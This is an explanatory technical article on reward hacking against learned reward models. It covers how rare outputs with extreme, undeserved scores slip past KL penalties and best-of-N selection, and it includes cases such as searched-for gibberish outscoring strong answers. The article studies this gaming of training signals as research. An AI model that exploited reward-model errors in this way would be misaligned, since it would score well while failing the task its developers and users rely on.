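# Reward hacking through extreme scores in learned reward models

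## Learned rewards, how they are optimised, and what a tail is

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores highly on its training signal without doing the task that the signal was meant to measure. For language models, the signal often comes from a reward model, which is usually trained on human comparisons to score each output. Developers then optimise the language model for high scores. In one form of reward hacking, a few outputs that the system would almost never produce receive scores far above their worth, and optimisation gains more from those outputs than from improving ordinary ones. This resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff determines the choice of an agent that weighs every payoff by its probability.

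The overrating can be very large. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, took the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how well such models judge answers, and trained a language model to find text that it would score highly. The language model ended up producing gibberish made of repeated fragments and scraps of several languages. Over 100 prompts, the gibberish averaged +43.78, against +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5, and all 800 gibberish responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) averaged −3.42, so the high scores belong to particular strings that took a search to find, not to strange text in general. The search also used a scrambled vocabulary, which took it well outside what a language model would ordinarily write. The experiment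 therefore proves that such errors exist, but not how often normal training would run into them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found errors in text closer to ordinary answers. Leading reward models gave high scores to answers with no punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

### From comparisons to a score

Let U be the learned score of an output, V its true value and X = U − V the error. The base policy is the language model before optimisation, and an output counts as rare if the base policy seldom samples it.

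To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people which answer is better. They then fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the 1950s that turns a difference in score into a probability of winning the comparison:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(a) − U(b)))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win 73% of the time, and one that scores three points higher should win 95% of the time. The training loss for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected), which is small when the answer people chose already scores higher.

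Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary, and V has to be measured on the same scale before an error of "ten points" means anything. Once the chosen answer leads by five points, the loss is 0.007, and widening the lead to fifty would lower it by almost nothing. Comparisons therefore determine which answer scores higher but hardly constrain the size of the lead. The gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers on average. Taken literally, the formula implies that people would prefer GPT-5's answer roughly four times in a trillion, which no set of human judgements could have supported.

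The more serious weakness concerns outputs unlike any in the data. The loss counts only the pairs that people judged, so the network has to extrapolate scores for these outputs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that were about equally accurate on data like their training data, and found that they diverged on other kinds of data. They could not all have been right where they disagreed, and measuring their accuracy on familiar data had not revealed the problem.

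McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, built a simulated world where they could see the loose region directly. The world had two rooms, and the true reward came from staying in the inner one. The agent that supplied the training examples mostly stayed there, so there were few examples from the outer room. The learned reward was sometimes highest in the outer room, and some new agents trained on it from scratch ended with almost no true reward. This is a toy world, but the mechanism does not obviously depend on its size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward hacking in language models in the same terms, as a shift away from the distribution of answers that people compared and towards a different one created by optimisation.

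How much damage can such a shift do? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound:

average error under the new policy ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)

C is the square root of the average, over the training distribution, of (new probability ÷ training probability)². It measures how far the new policy has moved onto outputs that were rare in the training data. Suppose a reward model is perfect except on one output, which makes up one in a million training outputs and is scored 100 points too high. The root-mean-square error is 0.1. If the new policy produces that output 1% of the time, C is about 10 and the average error is 1 point. If it always produces that output, C is 1,000 and the average error is 100 points. A larger test set from the same source would not help much, because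 it would need about a million outputs before the bad one was likely to appear. Tang and colleagues use scores between 0 and 1, but the inequality behind the bound does not require that limit.

### Two ways of optimising against the score

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an update makes higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. Small preferences in the reward compound as this cycle repeats. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such preference. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality tended to score outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins above outputs on the same task that did not. That personality came to produce 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT, though it accounted for only 2.5% of responses.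 This is evidence of amplification, but it does not establish that any score was extreme, because OpenAI reports how often the signal favoured the words and not by how many points.

The usual restraint is a KL penalty. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

E_π[U] is the average score of the new policy's outputs, π₀ is the base policy, the sum runs over all outputs y, and β sets how heavily moving away from π₀ is penalised. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely an output is under the new policy than under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree. A policy that always returned an output with base probability one in a thousand would have a divergence of 6.9 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For an output with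 base probability one in a million, the divergence would be 13.8 nats, so making the output a thousand times rarer only doubles the penalty.

The rationale is that the comparisons usually come from the base policy or from models like it, and a policy that stays near the base policy stays where the reward model has data. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the known solution of the penalised problem:

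π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β)

Optimisation multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. At β = 1, if one output scores 26 points higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 200 billion.

According to Lambert, a KL term was still the most popular restraint in 2026. It is no longer universal. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the teams behind the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models dropped it for tasks where fixed rules check the answer. They add that leaving it out risks reward hacking when a learned model supplies the score.

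Best-of-N changes no weights at all. It draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them and keeps the one with the highest U. Its effect is easiest to see in ranks. Give each output its score quantile u, the share of the base policy's outputs that score no higher, so that u = 0.99 marks the edge of the top 1%. If ties are negligible, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner of N draws has a quantile below u only if all N draws do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

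p(u) = N · u^(N−1)

The share of best-of-N winners that come from the top 1% of the base policy's outputs is therefore 1 − 0.99^N, which is 1% for a single draw, 15% at N = 16, 47% at N = 64 and 92% at N = 256. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Whether or Where?* that a defect confined to the top percentile can determine how a whole deployment behaves while barely changing any average over all outputs. At N = 64, the top 1% carries almost half the weight in the average true value of the outputs best-of-N chooses, but standard accuracy tests mostly measure the other 99%.

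Best-of-N also stays fairly close to the base policy. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL divergence is at most log N − (N−1)/N, or about 3.2 nats at N = 64. (Earlier work had treated this expression as the exact value.)

A huge score affects the two methods differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so an undeserved score of a million does no more harm than one just high enough to win. The output must also appear among the N draws, and a one-in-a-million output has only about a 0.006% chance of appearing when N = 64. The penalised objective, by contrast, depends directly on the size of the score, and once reinforcement learning has sampled an output, it can raise that output's frequency step by step.

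### Heavy and light tails

Everything so far depends on how common extreme scores are. The tail of a distribution is the probability P(X > x) that a draw X exceeds x, for large x. A tail is light if this probability falls at least as fast as some exponential in x, and heavy if it falls more slowly than every exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a heavy tail formally as one where e^(tx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

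The three standard distributions in the table range from light-tailed to heavy-tailed. The Gaussian has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the exponential has mean 1, and the Pareto distribution has P(X > x) = x⁻³ for x above 1. All three have a standard deviation of about 1.

| Distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 | Chance of exceeding 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | light | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 10⁻²¹⁷⁴ |
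| Exponential | light | 0.0067 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Pareto | heavy | 0.0080 | 0.0010 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The exponential and the Pareto have nearly the same probability of exceeding 5, and a few hundred samples would not tell them apart. In practice an exponential draw will never exceed 100, while a Pareto draw does so about once in a million, easily often enough to occur in a large training run. The distributions also differ in how likely an extreme value is to be even larger. A draw that exceeds 10 also exceeds 11 with probability 75% under the Pareto, 37% under the exponential and about 0.0025% under the Gaussian.

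The exponential is a natural border between heavy and light tails because the optimal policy contains the factor e^(U/β). If U has a heavy tail, this factor grows faster than the probability of high U shrinks, however large β is. If the tail is light, the probability shrinks faster than the factor grows once β is large enough.

A language model with a maximum output length has finitely many possible outputs, so some output has the highest score and no tail is strictly heavy under these definitions. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a tail effectively heavy when the scores reach large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits them well over their range. The tail depends on both the reward model and the base policy, because a different base policy makes different outputs rare. A heavy tail in U is not a defect if V accounts for it, since some answers may really be far better than the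 rest, but a heavy tail in X is dangerous. A tail exploit is an output that is rare under the base policy and has an extreme, undeserved score.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law states the problem in general terms. Kwa and colleagues quote Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Two of its forms matter for learned rewards. In the regressional form, choosing the highest U also selects for high X, so the chosen outputs are on average worse than their scores suggest. In the extremal form, optimisation produces outputs outside the range over which U tracked V, and that relation no longer holds.

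The gibberish is a clear case of the extremal form, since no person ever compared anything like it. The regressional form needs only ordinary noise. When that noise is Gaussian and independent of V, the effect is usually mild, and harder selection still raises true value, but by less than the scores indicate. Overoptimisation, where U still rises while V falls, requires more than this kind of noise. But if the error is heavy-tailed, noise alone can lead to what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart, in which the learned score grows without limit while true value stays at the base policy's level.

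## How rare outputs with extreme scores get past a KL penalty

Catastrophic Goodhart is possible because the average score and the KL penalty treat rare outputs differently. Both weight an output by how often the new policy produces it, but the average multiplies that frequency by the output's score, while the penalty multiplies it by the logarithm of how much more common the output has become. If scores in the tail grow faster than this logarithm, a policy can gain a lot of score from rare outputs with almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as one likes and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as one likes.

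### Raising the chance of a high score to c/t

The proof constructs such a distribution. Let p(t) = P(U > t) be the base policy's chance of scoring above t, and put the zero of the scale at the base policy's average score. Choose a number c and a threshold t larger than c. The new distribution gives scores above t a total probability of c/t in place of p(t). All scores above t become more likely by one common factor, and all the others become less likely by another. The new mean is

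(c/t − p(t)) · (E[U | U > t] − E[U | U ≤ t])

Scores above t average more than t. The remaining scores average less than zero, because the overall average is zero. The new mean is therefore greater than c − t·p(t) once t is large enough for c/t to exceed p(t). Because the original mean is finite, t·p(t) approaches zero as t grows, so the mean rises by at least about c.

The KL divergence has one term for each side of the threshold:

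KL = (c/t) · log((c/t) / p(t)) + (1 − c/t) · log((1 − c/t) / (1 − p(t)))

The term for scores below t is negative, so dropping it gives an upper bound. Replacing c/t by 1 inside the remaining logarithm makes the bound looser but simpler:

KL < c · log(1/p(t)) / t

If the tail is heavy, then for every a > 0, p(t) exceeds e^(−a·t) once t is large enough. Then log(1/p(t)) is less than a·t, and the KL divergence is less than a·c. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as t grows.

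The ratio log(1/p(t))/t determines whether rare outputs with extreme scores get past the KL penalty. It is the rarity of a score t, measured in nats, divided by the score itself. The table gives the exact KL divergence for four tails with c = 10.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Pareto, t⁻³ | e^(−√t) | Exponential, e^(−t) | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 0.67 | 9.7 | 500 |
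| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 0.26 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.092 | 9.99 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 0.0099 | 10.0 | 5,000,000 |

The Pareto gain is about 15 points, because Pareto scores above t average 1.5t. Even with β = 100, the penalty for a divergence of 0.0003 nats is only 0.03 points. The tail e^(−√t) eventually falls faster than any power of t, but it is still heavy, and the divergence it requires also goes to zero as t grows. For the exponential, the divergence approaches 10 nats, and for the Gaussian it grows without limit.

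Kwa and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a sequence in which the chance of exceeding t is t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. As t increases, the mean reward grows at least as fast as t^0.2, rather than rising by a fixed amount, while the KL divergence still goes to zero.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirms the result and gives an example closer to best-of-N. A selector takes the highest of n scores with a small probability ε and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose the probability of a score above x is e^(−√x), n is a million and ε is 1/log n, or about 7%. The average selected score is then about 17, against 2 for a random draw, and the KL divergence is at most 0.74 nats. As n grows with ε = 1/log n, the average grows without limit while the divergence stays bounded. If ε shrinks a little faster, as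 (log n)^(−1.5), the divergence goes to zero and the average still grows.

### What happens to true value

Theorem 1 concerns scores alone, and a heavy tail could consist of outputs that deserve their scores. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 2 covers the case where V is light-tailed: a KL divergence close to zero then keeps the average of V close to its base level. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a quantitative version. If the tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

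|E_π[V] − E_π₀[V]| ≤ √(2σ² · KL)

Mroueh states the inequality for the reward, but it holds for any quantity that depends on the output, including true value. With σ = 1, average true value can change by at most 0.55 at a divergence of 0.15 nats, and by at most 0.024 at 0.0003 nats. In the Pareto example, the learned score rises by about 15 in both cases, so nearly all of the gain is error.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence for the Gaussian cases in the table. Raising the mean of a Gaussian score by 10 standard deviations takes at least 50 nats by any method, and shifting the whole distribution up by that amount takes exactly 50. The c/t construction takes ten times as much at t = 100 because it is an inefficient way to raise the mean when the tail is light.

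The inequality requires light tails in both directions. Kwa and colleagues' corollary states that true value approaches a level "no higher than the base policy", so it could be lower. Suppose a few outputs are so harmful that V has a heavy lower tail. By Theorem 1 applied to −V, some policy with almost no KL divergence has an arbitrarily low average true value. If the same outputs also received extreme scores, optimisation would favour that policy.

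### The best objective any policy can reach

The same conclusion follows from a general formula for the penalised objective, which also shows what β can and cannot do. The optimal policy is π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(U(y)/β) / Z, where Z = E_π₀[e^(U/β)] makes the probabilities add up to one. Putting this formula into the definition of KL(π‖π*) and multiplying by β gives an identity that holds for every policy π when Z is finite, and which *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses to compare policies:

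β · log Z − (E_π[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)) = β · KL(π‖π*)

The right-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when π = π*. Hence

best achievable objective = β · log E_π₀[exp(U/β)]

Statisticians call this the Donsker–Varadhan formula. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) states that the formula requires the expectation of exp(U/β) to be finite, and that a policy can attain the maximum only if the expectation of |U|·exp(U/β) is finite too. If the expectation of exp(U/β) is infinite, so is the best objective. This follows because the formula does apply to scores capped at some level m, and the best capped objective grows without limit as m grows. Any policy does at least as well on the real scores as on the capped ones.

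For a Gaussian score with standard deviation σ, the formula gives a value σ²/(2β) above the mean, which is finite for every β. If the score is heavy-tailed, the value is infinite however large β is, so no penalty strength makes the problem well posed.

For an exponential score with P(U > x) = e^(−x), the highest achievable value of the objective is β · log(β/(β − 1)) when β is above 1 and infinite when β is 1 or less. For a tail of e^(−λx), the threshold is 1/λ. The c/t construction gives the same threshold, since raising the mean by c adds about c nats of KL divergence, for a net gain of about (1 − β)c, which grows without limit when β is below 1. Just above the threshold, the optimum exists but is very sensitive to β. At β = 2, the optimal policy has an average score of 2 and a KL divergence of 0.31 nats. These rise to 11 and 7.6 at β = 1.1, and to 101 and 95 at β = 1.01. A developer who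 lowers β in small steps could therefore see little change for a long time and then a very large one.

### When the error is light-tailed

In Theorem 4, which is not quite right as printed, Kwa and colleagues claim that if X and V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit and U has a continuous distribution, then average true value under the optimal policy goes to infinity as β falls to zero. This would mean that light-tailed error is harmless in the long run.

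Exponential tails count as light, but the formula above shows that no optimal policy exists for them once β is below the threshold, so there is no limit as β falls to zero. The theorem therefore needs U to have a tail thinner than every exponential, as a Gaussian does.

The result also requires the error X and the true value V to be independent, a condition that appears in the paper's section heading and discussion but not in the theorem itself. The factor e^(U/β) splits into e^(X/β) · e^(V/β), so under independence the optimal policy reweights V by e^(V/β), as it would if there were no error. If V is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average true value becomes 1/β, however noisy the error is. At β = 0.1 that average is 10, but error as variable as V raises the KL divergence from 50 nats to 100.

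If X has an exponential tail with rate 1 and V is still Gaussian, average true value is still 1/β, but β cannot go below 1, so true value can rise only to 1. Gui and colleagues find that when V is bounded and the error has a Laplace distribution (an exponential tail on each side), the average true value of the output selected by best-of-N levels off as N grows. It levels off at the same value that the penalised optimum approaches as β falls to its threshold. If V is uniform between −1 and 1 and the error has scale 1, both methods level off at about 0.31, while the maximum is 1.

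An example from Kwa and colleagues shows why it matters whether the error is independent of true value, V. V is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The error is Gaussian with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so the score is unbiased at every level of V and exact for the best outputs. Kwa and colleagues say that if an optimiser keeps only outputs above a rising score threshold, their average true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because within the noisy band a higher V still makes a high score more likely. The KL-penalised optimum has the same limit. The example meets every condition in the printed Theorem 4, yet average true value never exceeds 1. The best outputs are outnumbered at extreme scores because they have no error to raise their scores.

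### A rule for bounded scores

Since a real language model has finitely many outputs, its best objective is always finite. That does not make the penalty safe, because one undeserved score can still determine the optimal policy. Suppose a region of outputs has base probability q and scores r points above all the others. Under the optimal policy the odds of the region are

q · e^(r/β) / (1 − q)

For small q the region takes more than half of the probability once

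r > β · ln(1/q)

The right-hand side is the penalty on a policy that produces only outputs from the region. The table gives the score advantage at which a region starts to dominate the policy's outputs.

| Base probability q | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in a thousand | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.007 |
| one in a million | 13.8 | 1.38 | 0.014 |
| one in a billion | 20.7 | 2.07 | 0.021 |
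| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 230 | 23.0 | 0.23 |

With β = 0.1, an advantage of about 2.07 points is enough to give half of the probability to outputs that the base policy produces once in a billion samples. Their share rises abruptly with the advantage, from 0.3% at 1.5 points to 6% at 1.8, 91% at 2.3 and 99% at 2.5. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traces the loss of variety in a model's answers to the same effect, and gives β = 0.001 as a setting so low that the optimum is effectively a single solution.

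The rule depends on the level from which r is measured. If ordinary scores vary by much more than β, the penalised policy can improve a good deal without the region, and the region has to beat that improved policy. For ordinary scores that are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the improvement at β = 0.1 is 5 points after the KL penalty. A one-in-a-billion region then has to score about 7.07 above the mean, not 2.07.

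Any single long text is extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings, and their best one scored 1.9 points above the base level but had a base probability of about e^(−1340), so by the rule it would dominate only if β were below about 0.0014. A flaw that many texts share, such as high scores for answers without punctuation, can have a far larger q, because q is the combined probability of all those texts. Anyone checking a reward model should therefore estimate the probability of the whole class of outputs that share a flaw.

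A heavy tail can be seen as an endless series of such regions. For the Pareto tail t⁻³ and β = 10, scores above about 150 satisfy the rule, and the base policy produces them about three times in ten million. With β = 100, the threshold rises to about 2,300, which the base policy exceeds with probability around 8 × 10⁻¹¹. A stronger penalty therefore raises the threshold without removing the problem. This can still help in practice, because the penalty works if the reward model cannot produce a score above the threshold.

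Without a penalty, β and the threshold are both zero, so optimization favors the highest-scoring region however rare it is. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge", which limits how far a policy can move but doesn't correct the faulty score. The rule supports that description, because the policy still gains by moving to a region when the error in its score is larger than the penalty for reaching it.

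### From scores to whole texts

Theorem 1 is about distributions of scores, but training changes a model that writes one token at a time. Kwa and colleagues' Theorem 3 connects the two by using the facts that adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, and that the reward model scores only the finished text.

We can construct a new distribution over finished texts by multiplying the base probability of each text that scores above t by one factor and that of every other text by another, with the factors chosen so that the high-scoring texts have total probability c/t. Because the factor depends only on the score, texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities. The KL divergence between the new and base distributions of texts therefore equals the divergence between their distributions of scores, so the numbers in the first table also apply to texts.

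A language model can produce this distribution by choosing each token with the probability it has among the reweighted texts that begin the same way. The product of these probabilities over a text is the text's probability under the reweighted distribution. The KL divergence over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so if the total is small, the expected divergence at each token is small too.

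If the environment is random, the construction can fail. An agent that calls a search engine or talks to a user controls its own actions but not the replies. If its extreme scores come from unusually favourable replies, no policy can make those replies more common just by reweighting complete transcripts, so Theorem 3 does not cover this case. But the theorem does not rule out a similar failure, since an agent's own actions can also earn extreme scores.

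### One family of high-scoring policies

These theorems prove that certain policies exist, but not that optimisation ends with one of them. Kwa and colleagues describe the policies as "just one family" of high performers. With a heavy-tailed score and a fixed β, the objective has no upper limit, so there is no optimal policy. A policy can achieve enormous scores with almost no KL divergence, or with a large divergence and much better answers. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and divergence both grow, in which case true value might also rise. The outcome depends on the training process, including whether it ever samples a tail exploit.

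The researchers think a bad result is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a target by adjusting β during training. Theorem 2 then puts an upper limit on how far true value can rise. In their toy model, an AI system can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme the exploits are. Once the average score is large, giving up some quality lowers the score by much less than more extreme exploits can raise it.

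A small calculation supports this argument. Suppose ordinary outputs have scores equal to their true values, which are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and one worthless exploit has a score of a million and a base probability of 10⁻¹⁸. If the KL divergence is limited to 1 nat, the policy with the highest average score produces the exploit about 2.7% of the time. Its average score is about 27,000, but its average true value rises by only about 0.00004. Using the whole nat to favor better ordinary outputs would raise the average true value by 1.41. The highest-scoring policy stays within the KL limit, but almost all of its divergence from the base policy comes from the exploit.

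Kwa and colleagues describe a similar result for an objective that combines a KL penalty with a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, of the average score. Once the average score is high enough for the function to flatten out, further gains come only from reducing the divergence. A policy that reaches a high score through rare exploits can reduce the divergence by staying almost identical to the base policy, so its true value also stays at the base level.

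### Whether "catastrophic" is the right word

Kwa and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic because it is no better than not optimising at all. Some readers have objected that this overstates the matter, because a developer who ends at the base level has wasted the training but is no worse off than before. Kwa and colleagues replied that they meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", the term for a neural network losing its ability at one task while it trains on another, which does not imply results much worse than chance. They also wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when the error is independent of true value. Under that assumption, selecting for high scores cannot push true value below the base level.

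Their more substantial reply is that alignment training has failed if it leaves a model no better aligned than before. For a sufficiently powerful system, behaving like an unaligned base model could be disastrous. This is a reasonable point about such systems, but it is weaker for a chatbot whose base policy is already fairly well behaved.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses the word "catastrophic" more strictly. It calls performance catastrophic when it falls below a safety threshold, which is set no higher than the best performance possible for a policy that has no information about its environment or what its designer wants. For example, a robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but does little damage. By this definition, a return to the base policy's performance is catastrophic only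 if the base policy is already below the threshold.

Average true value can also fall below the base level, even without heavy tails. Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-N with Gaussian error that was noisier for poor outputs than for good ones. True value had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the worst case, average true value fell by 1.94 from its peak as N grew and ended below the level from random selection. The KL-penalised optimum has the same weakness. If outputs of true value v have Gaussian error with standard deviation σ(v), the optimal policy multiplies their probability by exp(v/β + σ(v)²/(2β²)). As β falls, the noise term grows faster than the value term, so the policy moves towards the outputs that the reward model scores least reliably.

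In the Pareto example with t = 1,000, one output in a hundred is an exploit, so a service that gave a million answers a day would send out 10,000 exploits. An average at the base level does not show whether those answers are gibberish that users ignore or instructions that someone follows.

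## What an extreme score says about true quality

A KL penalty limits how often a policy produces high-scoring outputs, but it does not determine whether those outputs are good. If an output has a very high learned score U, how high is its true value V likely to be? This question arises every time best-of-N selects an output, and the selected output's score rises with N.

One way to answer it is to treat selection as conditioning: take all the outputs that score s and average their true values. If the error X is independent of V, Bayes' rule gives

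P(V = v | U = s) ∝ P(V = v) · p(s − v)

where p is the probability density of the error. An output of true value v needs an error of exactly s − v to score s, so the answer depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they grow.

### The optimiser's curse

Even when scores are unbiased, the highest one tends to overestimate true quality. *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler, gives an example with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each option's estimate has independent Gaussian error with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so it overstates the chosen option's value by an average of 0.85. With 64 equally good outputs and the same kind of error, the average overestimate would be about 2.3.

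Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results but still found that the expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse falls as the options' true values move further apart. Their remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge about the options, which pulls high estimates down.

If V and X are both Gaussian and independent, the size of the correction is known exactly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula:

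E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[U]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When true quality and error have equal variances, an output that scores 10 points above average is on average 5 points better than average. If both variances are 1, the best-of-64 winner has an average score of 3.3 and an average true value of 1.7. With 1,000 outputs, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3. On average, half of every gain in score is error, but true value keeps rising. The correction shrinks every score by the same proportion, so it doesn't change which output wins. A developer can use it only to estimate the winner's true value.

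### What happens as the threshold rises

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about the outputs that score above a threshold t, as t grows. Both require X and V to be independent.

In Theorem 5 the error has a heavy tail, and the average true value of the selected outputs approaches E[V], the base policy's average, as the threshold rises. This happens because a heavy tail becomes very flat. Suppose the error X satisfies P(X > x) = x⁻³. An output with V = 2 needs an error above 98 to pass a threshold of 100, while an output with V = 0 needs an error above 100. The better output is only 6% more likely to pass, and at a threshold of 1,000 it is only 0.6% more likely. If the error were Gaussian with standard deviation 1, the better output would be about 10⁸⁶ times more likely to pass a threshold of 100.

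The theorem has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed: P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) → 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂. When two such errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for it.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

The proof divides the selected outputs by true value. Those with moderate V pass the threshold at nearly equal rates, so selection hardly changes their proportions. Outputs with very low V are rare to begin with. Outputs in which V and X each supply a large part of the score are also rare, because a subexponential error tends to reach the threshold on its own. In the remaining outputs, V alone is close to t. Each adds about t to the total, so their probability must shrink faster than P(X > t)/t, which the third condition ensures.

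Theorem 6 covers errors with tails thinner than any exponential. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 and V has a finite mean but no upper limit, the average true value of the selected outputs goes to infinity as the score threshold t rises. For any level c, an output with V below c needs an error above t − c to be selected, while an output with V above c + 1 can be selected with an error of only t − c − 1. As t grows, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the smaller one, so the share of selected outputs with V below c goes to zero. This holds however thin the tail of V is.

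If V has the heavier tail, V and X swap roles in Theorem 5, and extreme scores come almost entirely from real quality. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the Alignment Forum post from which the paper grew, gives an example with equally heavy tails. When V and X both have densities proportional to e^(−√|x|), a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from quality or almost entirely from error.

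Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N with N from 1 to 65,536. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and most of the error distributions a standard deviation of 1, so that quality affected ordinary scores more than error did. With Gaussian error, true value kept rising. In five of the six cases with lognormal or Student-t error, it rose until N reached about 100 to 1,000 and then fell. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the range. With Lévy error, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, selection never clearly improved on a random draw. They ran only 100 trials per setting, but the turning points are at values of N that developers can use in practice.

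### Three outcomes when true value has a maximum

Exponential error satisfies the conditions of neither theorem, since P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) stays at a constant value. Also, many measures of quality have a maximum: an answer cannot be more than entirely correct. Gui and colleagues cover both points with one formula for bounded V and independent error. It uses the slope

ψ(x) = −d/dx log p(x)

which measures how many nats rarer an error becomes for each extra point. Let λ be the limit of ψ(x) as x grows. At extreme scores, the average true value approaches

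E[V · e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)]

An output that is one point better needs one point less error to reach the same score x, which makes that score about λ nats more likely. Here λ is the slope of the error's negative log density at x. For Gaussian error with standard deviation σ, λ is x/σ², which grows without limit, so selecting for extreme scores yields the best outputs. For Laplace error with scale b, λ is 1/b, and average true value levels off. For Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, λ is roughly (ν + 1)/x. As x grows, λ falls to zero, so the weights e^(λV) all approach 1 and average true value returns to the base policy's average.

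Suppose that answers are right half the time, with V = 1 for a right answer and V = 0 for a wrong one. A right answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong one scores s when its error is s, so the odds that an answer scoring s is right are p(s − 1)/p(s). The table gives the chance of being right for three error distributions with the same variance, 0.5: a Gaussian, a Laplace with scale 0.5, and a rescaled Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom.

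| Learned score | Gaussian | Laplace | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 90% |
| 2 | 95% | 88% | 90% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 88% | 82% |
| 5 | 99.99% | 88% | 70% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 88% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88% | 51% |

With Student-t error, the chance that an answer is right peaks at 93%, at a score of about 1.4, and falls towards 50% at higher scores. Yet this reward model would do best of the three on the usual test, scoring a right answer above a wrong one 90% of the time, compared with 86% for Laplace error and 84% for Gaussian error. This is because, for a given variance, a heavy-tailed distribution has more very small errors to balance its few huge ones, and a comparison of two typical answers mostly involves the small ones.

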